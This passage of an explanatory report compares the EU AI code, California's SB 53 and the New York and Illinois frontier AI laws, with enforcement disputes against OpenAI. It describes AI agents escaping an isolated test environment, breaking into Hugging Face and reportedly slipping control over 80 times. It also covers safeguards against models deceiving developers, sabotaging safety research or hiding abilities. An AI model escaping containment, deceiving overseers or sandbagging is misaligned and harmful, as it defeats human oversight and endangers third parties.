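The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of the law, so a signatory with lenient criteria could follow its framework faithfully and accept risks that another company would refuse. The public may not be able to compare the two companies, because under the code signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary". METR explains this as necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, although AI Frontiers describes publishing summaries as a general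 requirement. The AI Office may therefore know much more about a company's promises than the company's customers do.

The framework commitment does not require the AI Office to approve a company's framework. The company creates the framework, puts it into effect and notifies the office. The 2025 adequacy assessments covered the code, not the frameworks that companies would write under it, so they were not ratification in Braithwaite's sense. The AI Office can still read a framework and tell the company that the framework falls short, and the Commission can later find that the company's measures do not satisfy Article 55. American officials checked fish processors' plans in much the same way.

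### Classifying the code and the framework

The six jobs that separate the types of self-regulation have different answers for the two documents.

| Job | The code of practice | A signatory's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | The EU legislature | The developer, by signing the code |
| Writing | Thirteen experts whom the AI Office appointed | The developer, within the code's requirements |
| Approving | The AI Office and the AI Board in 2025; the Commission for later codes | The developer, which notifies the AI Office |
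| Monitoring | The Commission and the AI Board | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office |
| Punishing | The Commission, for a breach of the Act | The Commission, if the conduct also breaches the Act |
| Amending | Officials, experts and companies, through a new drafting process | The developer, which notifies the AI Office |

The arrangement in the left-hand column resembles sanctioned self-regulation in one respect, because officials assessed a text before companies could rely on it. But in Black's definition the industry writes the rules, and here it only contributed to them. The arrangement also fits poorly with co-regulation as Ayres and Braithwaite used the word, meaning self-regulation by an industry association under government oversight, because no association wrote this code or polices it.

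The code is also partly coerced self-regulation. If nobody had finished a code, or if officials had found it inadequate, Article 56 would have let the Commission impose common rules, and the Digital Omnibus left that power in place. Developers therefore had a reason to help with the code even if they disliked it. They would have had to meet Articles 53 and 55 in any case, so the threat was that the Commission would fill in the details itself.

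The EU once had an official definition of co-regulation, set out in a 2003 agreement on better law-making between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Under co-regulation, a legislative act entrusts recognised parties in a field, such as companies, social partners, non-governmental organisations and associations, with achieving the legislature's objectives. Under self-regulation, as the agreement defined it, such parties adopt common guidelines for themselves. Another early EU definition of self-regulation, which *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) quotes, covers "common rules, codes of conduct" and voluntary agreements.

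The code plainly fails the 2003 test for self-regulation, since outsiders wrote it for the companies. It passes part of the test for co-regulation. A legislative act provides for the code and sets the objectives, and the test lists recognised parties only as examples, so independent experts could perhaps count. It is harder to show that the act "entrusts" the objectives to those parties. The AI Act imposes its duties directly on each provider and makes the Commission enforce them, so the legislature did not leave its objectives to the people who wrote or signed the code.

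The 2003 agreement also ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. The code lists the protection of fundamental rights among its objectives, and how much catastrophic risk a society should accept is surely a political choice. A strict reading of the agreement would therefore have weighed against using co-regulation here. The restriction has no legal effect today because a 2016 agreement replaced the 2003 one and did not repeat the definition.

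### A new type of co-regulation, or guidance on a binding law

Many writers nevertheless call the code co-regulatory. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* describes it as "no formal EU law but rather a co-regulatory instrument" and calls the drafting process unique. The university has an interest in the subject, since its law professor Alexander Peukert had a leading role in the drafting. *Debatable efficiency of soft laws*, by Braun and Harasimiuk, says the Act uses co-regulation because the technology changes quickly and private experts can revise a code faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

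The case for treating the code as a new type of co-regulation depends on how it differs from earlier EU instruments. Under the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, companies or their representative bodies prepare codes of conduct and take responsibility for them. Standards bodies write harmonised standards, aiming for consensus. For the AI code, officials organised the process, independent experts chose the wording, companies decided whether to sign, and officials then judged whether the text was adequate. No one group controlled all of these steps, so classing the code as either industry-written rules or ordinary government regulation would miss how control was divided.

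Under this arrangement no participant cast a formal vote, and it can be hard to say who is responsible for a bad rule. The experts can point out that officials accepted the text and companies signed it, while officials can say that they did not write it.

The best counter-argument is that the code isn't self-regulation of any kind. METR calls it "an elaboration on the EU AI Act", which suggests it is closer to official guidance. The statute sets the binding rules, the regulator enforces them, and the code describes what the regulator will probably accept. Prović, who works at the AI Office, writes that the code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. On this view, the experts did a job that Commission staff could have done by writing guidelines, and asking companies to sign was a way to find out which of them intended to follow the advice.

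A related view is that the code is soft law, meaning rules that are not formally binding but still have practical or legal effects. In *Soft Law, Hard Risks?*, Böswald (2025) discusses the codes under the Digital Services Act as "soft law paths" to compliance and compares them with those under the AI Act. She also calls them co-regulatory mechanisms. The two labels are compatible because "soft law" describes a rule's legal force and "co-regulation" describes how public and private bodies share the work of making and applying it. Ogus kept these two scales apart for the same reason.

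METR's description is therefore a stronger objection to the co-regulation label than the soft-law view is. The label fits the parts of the code that restate a statutory duty, such as reporting serious incidents, but fits the safety framework less well. METR's comparison of the laws lists frameworks as something the code adds to the Act's requirements, and a company that has not signed the code could in principle satisfy Article 55 without one. "Expert-drafted co-regulation" is a reasonable name for the code, provided that nobody takes the name to mean that the industry wrote the code.

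The framework most closely fits management-based regulation without prior approval, with the code as an optional way to carry out the planning. It is not co-regulation in the industry-wide sense, because it is one company's own document. It resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation in that a firm writes rules for itself while a public authority watches and can impose fines. But the authority does not ratify the rules, and a company can avoid the duty to write a framework by not signing the code. Even for a signatory, breaking the framework is not listed as a separate offence, whereas California's SB 53 does penalise it.

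### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not fine model providers for breaking them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a start-up with almost no sales. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

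The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, ignored a formal request for information, gave false or misleading answers, refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate, or failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested. Prović notes that in extreme cases the Commission can also call for a model to be taken off the market, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

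It is uncertain whether these powers will deter the largest developers. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that many of them spent far more than they earned and might treat a fine as a manageable cost. Prović was more concerned about whether the AI Office could hire enough skilled staff to question well-funded companies, and whether it would withstand pressure from the American government. Under the Digital Omnibus, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure and no sum is specified.

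The omnibus also widened the office's powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The office can now inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a company under investigation offers commitments that would solve the problem, the office can make them binding and later fine the company for breaking them. Article 93 of the Act already gave the Commission a similar power to accept binding commitments from providers of systemic-risk models.

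Binding commitments come closer to Braithwaite's model than frameworks do. The company proposes a rule for itself, a public authority accepts it, and the company can no longer drop it at will. But officials would use this power after a specific concern had arisen, whereas Braithwaite wanted them to approve a company's rules before any trouble arose.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly announced any fine, formal order or formal information request against a model provider under these powers by December 2026. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the powers were only four months old and officials can question a company without telling the public.

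### The sample commitment for a signatory

Suppose the developer in the sample commitment signed the safety chapter and included its promise about the monitoring system in the framework it gave the AI Office. If it then released the model in Europe after the monitoring system had failed its tests, it would break its commitment to implement the framework. It would also break its commitment to put adequate safeguards in place if the risk without monitoring was unacceptable by its own criteria.

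The AI Office should learn of the problem early, because the developer must send its Model Report before the release. To report honestly, the developer would have to explain why the risk was acceptable even though the promised safeguard did not work. But it would not need the office's permission to release the model. The Commission would have to act quickly to prevent the release, or ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

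To impose a fine, the Commission would probably have to show that the developer had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, as Article 55 requires. The developer could argue that its other safeguards were good enough. A similar defence failed for Chrysler only because its approved terms were binding in themselves. An AI developer's framework is not binding in itself under EU law, so the defence remains open. It would not be easy to win, because the developer had itself declared the monitoring system necessary and the Commission could use the framework as evidence.

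A developer that cared only about money would compare the cost of waiting with the expected fine. If waiting cost it €50 million in lost sales and the maximum fine was €600 million, it would wait only if it thought the chance of that fine was more than one in twelve. The chance would have to be higher for a smaller fine, which the Commission may well choose for a first offence.

The developer might instead delete the promise from its framework just before the release. It could notify the AI Office of the change without waiting for consent, and there would then be no broken promise to cite. But the developer would still have a duty under the Act to mitigate the risk, and the office could ask whether a framework without the safeguard was still "state-of-the-art", as the code requires. Deleting the promise therefore protects a developer less in Europe than it would under a purely voluntary policy.

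The code's duty to implement the framework would cover the promise only if the developer had included it in the framework it wrote for the AI Office. If the promise appeared only in the developer's voluntary policy, the Commission could still cite that policy as evidence of what the developer considered safe.

### The sample commitment for a non-signatory

A developer that had refused to sign the code would have made no promise under it to write a framework, follow it or send a Model Report. It would still have to comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it did so. If it had presented its safety framework as its "alternative adequate means of compliance", releasing the model without the monitoring system would undermine its case. The Commission could reject the explanation, ask for better safeguards and, if it found an infringement, impose a fine up to the same maximum as for a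 signatory.

If the developer had relied on other measures, such as strict checks on who could use the model, the broken promise would matter less. The Commission would have to judge whether those measures controlled the risk of cyber attacks, and it might find that they did. Not signing would have given the developer some freedom, but it would have to defend its methods without the code's support and could not cite commitments under the code when the Commission set a fine.

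Neither developer would come under these rules if it kept the model off the EU market. AI Frontiers concluded that the code does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research and development. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that released the model only to American customers could break its promise without breaching Article 55, even if one of those customers used the model to attack a European hospital.

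## California's SB 53, 2025 to 2026

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes it an offence for a developer to break its safety framework. Under the EU's rules, a breach can count as evidence against the developer but is not an offence in itself. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and notes that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

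The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that the major developers had already "voluntarily" made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all of them reported enough. The bill turned that practice into a legal duty, which is the kind of regulatory "creep" that Australian businesses complained about in the 1990s.

### Companies and risks the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the full text of the statute. The statute applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by training an existing model further.

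Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, so a small developer would qualify if its parent company had enough revenue. *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer from the Brookings Institution, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

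Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, but they must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's penalty section mentions only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under the Act for breaching these duties. A start-up with plenty of investment but few sales could therefore train a very capable model without having to write a framework or risking a fine under the Act for failing to report on the model.

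The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only three ways a model could contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. It excludes harmful manipulation, which the EU code includes, and cyberattacks in which the model does the technical work under close human supervision.

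### What a framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Five concern the risk itself: how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight. The other five are the use of national, international and industry standards, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents, internal governance, and revisions to the framework.

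The statute does not specify where a threshold should be or which safeguard should follow from it, and it does not clearly require outside evaluation. A developer that wrote "we use outside evaluators when we consider it useful" would arguably meet the requirement to describe its approach. But the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a page of general principles should not qualify. It is for the courts to decide how much detail a protocol needs.

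The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The Act does not define "material" or require the developer to give notice before the change takes effect.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than its release. In its report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put this information in the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model. It may leave out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep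 the full version for five years.

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It can instead propose another "reasonable schedule" and follow that.

### False statements, incidents and employees

A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it carries out or complies with its framework. No frontier developer may mislead people about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments that softened the bill. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework might avoid a penalty for claiming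 to comply but still be penalized for not complying.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis notes that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

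A company may therefore have to report a break-in by an AI agent that damages only a few servers, depending largely on whether the model deceived its developer. Outsiders will have trouble checking how companies decide which incidents to report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

The office may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict. Brookings describes this deference as broader and cites the EU AI Act as an example of a federal standard, but the clause covers only incident reporting and only American federal rules.

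Employees may be the attorney general's best source of information about a broken promise. A developer cannot punish staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general that it has violated the Act. METR points out that all California-based employees have some protection when they report a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The final bill dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly's analysis. Unlike Braithwaite's model, SB 53 does not require any employee to report violations.

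### Who can seek a penalty

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under the Act. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

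Customers, competitors and victims cannot sue for non-compliance, as the National Law Review notes. The penalties section also does not empower the attorney general to have a model withdrawn or a release delayed. He would have to seek such a court order under another law, and the Act leaves his other powers in place.

### Enforced, but not ratified

For large developers, SB 53 is enforced self-regulation in both of Ayres and Braithwaite's senses. It requires them to write a framework, and the attorney general can sue them if they don't follow it.

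Nobody in government has to approve a developer's framework. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but it has no power to accept or reject the developer's thresholds. The attorney general could argue that a framework does not comply because it does not cover all ten required subjects, but only after the developer publishes it.

| Job | Who does it under SB 53 |
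|---|---|
| Starting | The California legislature |
| Writing | Each large developer, on ten required subjects |
| Approving | The developer |
| Monitoring | The developer, its employees, readers of the published documents and state officials |
| Punishing | The courts, if the attorney general sues |
| Amending | The developer, which must publish and justify material changes within 30 days |

Unlike Braithwaite's full model, SB 53 has no approval step and lets the developer control amendments. The closest precedent is the American rule on oil-spill plans, but those plans needed an engineer's certificate, while a developer's framework needs no outsider's signature.

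### The rival labels

Black's term "mandated self-regulation" describes the first step well, because the legislature set a broad framework of subjects and required developers to write the rules within it. The term fits the writing and enforcement of those rules less well. In Black's definition, a collective such as a trade association does both, but in California each company writes its own rules, and a public prosecutor can act on a breach without waiting for the company to discipline anyone.

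SB 53 also fits Coglianese and Lazer's "management-based regulation", because it requires planning and leaves most of the content to the firm. Of the options in their model, it uses the combined one, which requires firms both to plan and to carry out the plan. But the label also covers Article 55 of the EU AI Act, so using it alone hides a difference between the two laws. Under Article 55, a regulator asks whether the developer has mitigated the risk, while under SB 53 a California court would ask whether the developer did what it had written down.

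Many lawyers treat SB 53 mainly as a disclosure law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, summarised it as new "disclosure, reporting, and transparency obligations", and Brookings calls it "governance by transparency". They have good reasons, since the statute has "Transparency" in its name, the legislature declared that it intended to increase transparency, and most of the clauses concern publishing or reporting something.

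If a developer published an excellent framework, ignored it and openly admitted this, it would owe a penalty under SB 53, even though it would not have broken a pure disclosure law, because it told the truth. The disclosure label therefore fits most of the Act but not the clause that penalizes developers for failing to follow their own frameworks.

Brookings also calls the Act "co-regulation" and compares it to regulatory sandboxes in finance, where companies try out products under supervision. The comparison is loose, because no official supervises a developer's tests under SB 53. The Act also isn't co-regulation in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense, because no industry association is involved. It comes closer to the Australian definition, which depends on legislative backing.

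"Enforced self-regulation without ratification" is the most exact name for the framework duty, because it covers both what California took from Braithwaite's model and what it left out. The Act can still be called management-based.

### A reason to promise less

Without an approval step, the developer decides how much of its conduct the attorney general can punish. A company that promises to "consider appropriate monitoring" has made a promise it almost cannot break, so it takes on less legal risk than a more careful company that promises not to release a dangerous model until its monitoring works. Both may have complied with the duty to describe their safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer had warned in general terms that a duty to follow one's own plan can discourage good planning.

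Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). He said a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it, and that it can change the plan as needed.

Defenders of the law can reply that several provisions limit this. A developer cannot avoid a difficult subject altogether, because the ten topics include thresholds, safeguards and internal use. It must also publish its framework, so journalists, employees, customers and competitors can see whose promises are weakest. If it later removes a strong promise, it must publicly explain why.

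Publication is probably the most useful of these. A signatory to the EU code may have to show its full framework only to the AI Office, whereas in California anyone can compare two companies' frameworks line by line. But comparison pressures a company only if people care about the result, and readers may not notice when a company changes "will" to "may". In 2025, Stelling and colleagues had found plenty of such vague wording in frameworks that were already public.

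The duty to justify changes only weakly constrains developers, because no official assesses a developer's justification and the Act sets no standard for it. A developer could write that a rule had become outdated or that it wanted to keep up with competitors. It couldn't safely give a false reason, since that could count as a misleading statement about how it manages risk. The duty gives the public a dated record of each material change, but a developer willing to defend an unpopular change can still make it.

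The topic list prevents gaps in coverage but does not raise the standard within a topic. Even the item on best practices only requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating them, not to adopt them.

The small penalty reduces the temptation to make promises vague. For example, if a developer sees a one in five chance that it will break a firm promise and pay the maximum for one violation, its expected fine is $200,000. Hardly any company with billions in revenue would rewrite its safety framework to save that much. A developer is more likely to worry about the publicity of a lawsuit, the internal documents that a court case could expose, and private claims under other laws that cite the broken promise. A larger fine would deter more breaches, but without an approval step it would also give developers a stronger reason to make their promises vague.

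### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Nolan, the framework calls for special measures at that level of cyber risk to keep a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these measures in place before the release.

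OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model has both a High cyber rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model.

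The model had other protections. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, the company had trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and automated monitors sent suspicious high-risk traffic to an older, less capable model. These measures mainly address misuse by customers, whereas the dispute was about dangers from the model's own behaviour.

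Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any uncertainty before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

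It is hard to say from the public evidence who was right. OpenAI's reading would have been much more persuasive if the company had published it before relying on it. But the allegation came from an advocacy group reading documents from outside the company, and a company's interpretation of its own rule isn't wrong just because it is convenient. A court would have to determine what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken that promise. If an agency had approved the framework first, it could have asked OpenAI whether High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards, and the answer would have been on record.

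The rule on changes did not apply if OpenAI's clarification only explained what the framework already meant. But if it narrowed the promise, it may have been a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised text and a justification within 30 days. The Act has no procedure for getting an official answer in advance on whether the rule applies.

A representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any action under SB 53 over this release by late 2026. This does not clear OpenAI, because an investigation can remain confidential and the office may still have been recruiting the people it needed. In February 2026, The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported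 that Attorney General Rob Bonta was "beefing up" his in-house expertise on AI.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta did take OpenAI to court later in the year, over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, at which its framework requires safeguards before development can continue. If they were right, OpenAI might have broken its framework before releasing the models. SB 53 could apply to such a breach because the law requires frameworks to cover internal use too.

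In September Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack, and around the start of October he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

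These allegations closely resemble what SB 53 forbids, but the complaint's caption cites two older laws: California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance. A breach of SB 53 might still help to prove that a practice was unlawful.

The state likely chose the older laws partly because they offer more remedies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. SB 53 allows a fine up to 400 times larger for a single violation but no other remedy, and the state wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

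OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on the claims.

The attorney general also complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Whoever is right, the dispute suggests that an official may struggle to learn about a company's conduct beyond what SB 53 requires it to publish. Under Braithwaite's model, inspectors would have been auditing the company's compliance group long before a lawsuit.

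Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. The plaintiffs cannot seek SB 53's penalties, but they can seek an injunction under the older law.

### The sample commitment in California

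Suppose the developer in the sample commitment is large enough for the law to apply, and its published framework promises not to release the model until the monitoring system works. If it releases the model before then, it fails to comply with its own framework. The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone had used the model in an attack. The attorney general's case would also be easier than the European Commission's, because the developer could not escape liability just by showing that its other safeguards were good enough.

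The developer has to publish a transparency report no later than the release, summarising the steps it took to follow its framework. If it is honest about the monitoring system, it gives the attorney general evidence of the first violation. If it claims that the system works, it probably commits a second, and the good-faith exception would not help a company that had seen the failed tests.

The developer's best argument might be that its promise was never part of the statutory framework. The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and it counts a cyberattack as such a risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The developer promised a system to catch customers who use the model for attacks, and it could claim that a customer who directs an attack is overseeing it. The state could answer that the customer has little to oversee when the model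 finds and exploits flaws by itself. The state seems to have the better argument, particularly if the promise appears in the document that the developer published to comply with the Act. A promise found only in a separate voluntary policy would be harder to enforce.

If the developer won on that point, it could still face a claim under the Unfair Competition Law for misleading the public. If it lost, it would pay a penalty but could keep selling the model, unless the attorney general obtained an injunction under another law. A hospital that had suffered an attack would receive none of the penalty.

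Deleting the promise on the morning of the release would help the developer much more in California than under Braithwaite's model. No official could refuse the change, and the new framework would no longer forbid the release. The developer would have 30 days to publish a justification, and customers could use the model in the meantime. It would face more legal risk if it changed the rule internally but left the old promise on its website. The Act does not settle whether an unpublished change replaces a published commitment, and readers could reasonably say that the website had misled them.

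### Maximum fines in California and the EU

The maximum penalties differ greatly. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would face an EU penalty of up to $600 million, or 3% of turnover.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | A breach of the Act, such as failing to mitigate a systemic risk | A breach of the Californian statute, such as failing to follow the developer's own framework |
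| Maximum fine | $600 million | $1 million per violation |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 3% | 0.005% per violation |
| Who imposes it | The European Commission | A court, if the attorney general sues |

The developer in this example takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. California would have to prove 600 violations, each serious enough to warrant the maximum penalty, to match the European figure.

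It is unclear how many violations a single release involves, because the Act has no daily penalty and no rule for counting violations. The attorney general might treat the release as one violation and a false transparency report as another, for a total of $2 million. He could try to count each day on the market or each customer separately, but nothing in the text expressly supports this, and the developer would contest it.

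If waiting for the monitoring system would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales, a $2 million fine would not change its decision, even if it were certain to pay. The fine would have to cover more than 50 violations before waiting became cheaper, or more than 200 if the developer thought it had a one in four chance of having to pay. With the $10 million maximum from the earlier version of the bill, also applied to each violation, a developer certain to be fined would have broken even at five violations.

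## State laws that add auditors and registration, 2025 to 2026

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty when a developer breaks its safety framework, but he has to learn of the breach mostly from documents the developer writes. Since SB 53 passed, New York, Illinois and California have passed laws that give outsiders a larger role in monitoring developers. Illinois requires an annual outside audit. New York and Illinois make large developers register with a state office, and California will register the auditors.

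An outsider can check whether a framework exists, whether the developer follows it, or whether following it would keep the risk acceptably low. If auditors check that developers keep their promises, the scheme becomes verified self-regulation in Black's sense, but the promises stay the same. Only a judgment on whether the promises are adequate comes close to ratification, which also requires someone with the power to send a weak framework back.

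### New York's registration duty

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the first version of the law on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's size thresholds and ten required subjects, and it also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas a framework under California's law need only describe how the developer "approaches" it.

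New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The requirement differs from a licence in that the Act contains no safety test for registering and no ground for the responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, to refuse a complete statement. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The amended text contains no date earlier than 1 January 2027, although some accounts say registration starts in November 2026.

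Registration identifies developers to officials and makes developers share the cost of running the scheme, but it does not involve checking their frameworks. The office can make rules, and the Act specifically lets it consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. It might also use this power to specify how much detail "in detail" requires, which would make the vaguest promises harder to write. But the Act does not mention approving the frameworks that developers submit, so New York's scheme, like California's, remains enforced self-regulation without ratification.

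Legislators in both states had considered going further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required outside review and that the sponsors dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

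### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law's other provisions follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the "same core regulatory template" as the other two states' laws.

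The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register from 2027, and to have a framework and hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor examines compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, published reports and misleading statements. That section requires developers to write a framework and comply with it, so the auditor has to check both. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge enough power to do the job.

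The auditor does not have to decide whether a capability threshold is low enough or a safeguard strong enough. Two provisions bear on that question indirectly. Like SB 53, the Act requires actual protocols and bans misleading statements. An auditor could therefore refuse to accept a framework made up only of slogans, and should report any test results that contradict the company's public claims. But the auditor has no basis for rejecting a lenient framework if the developer is honest about its leniency.

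The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as Coglianese and Lazer warned. The Act does not limit how many years the same firm can audit a developer or specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

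The auditor has much better access than a regulator or a journalist. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The final report must describe any material deviation from the Act's requirements, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements.

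Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public. It must also send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act still allows redactions to protect things such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. Another clause excludes unredacted reports held by officials from public records, which suggests officials may sometimes obtain one.

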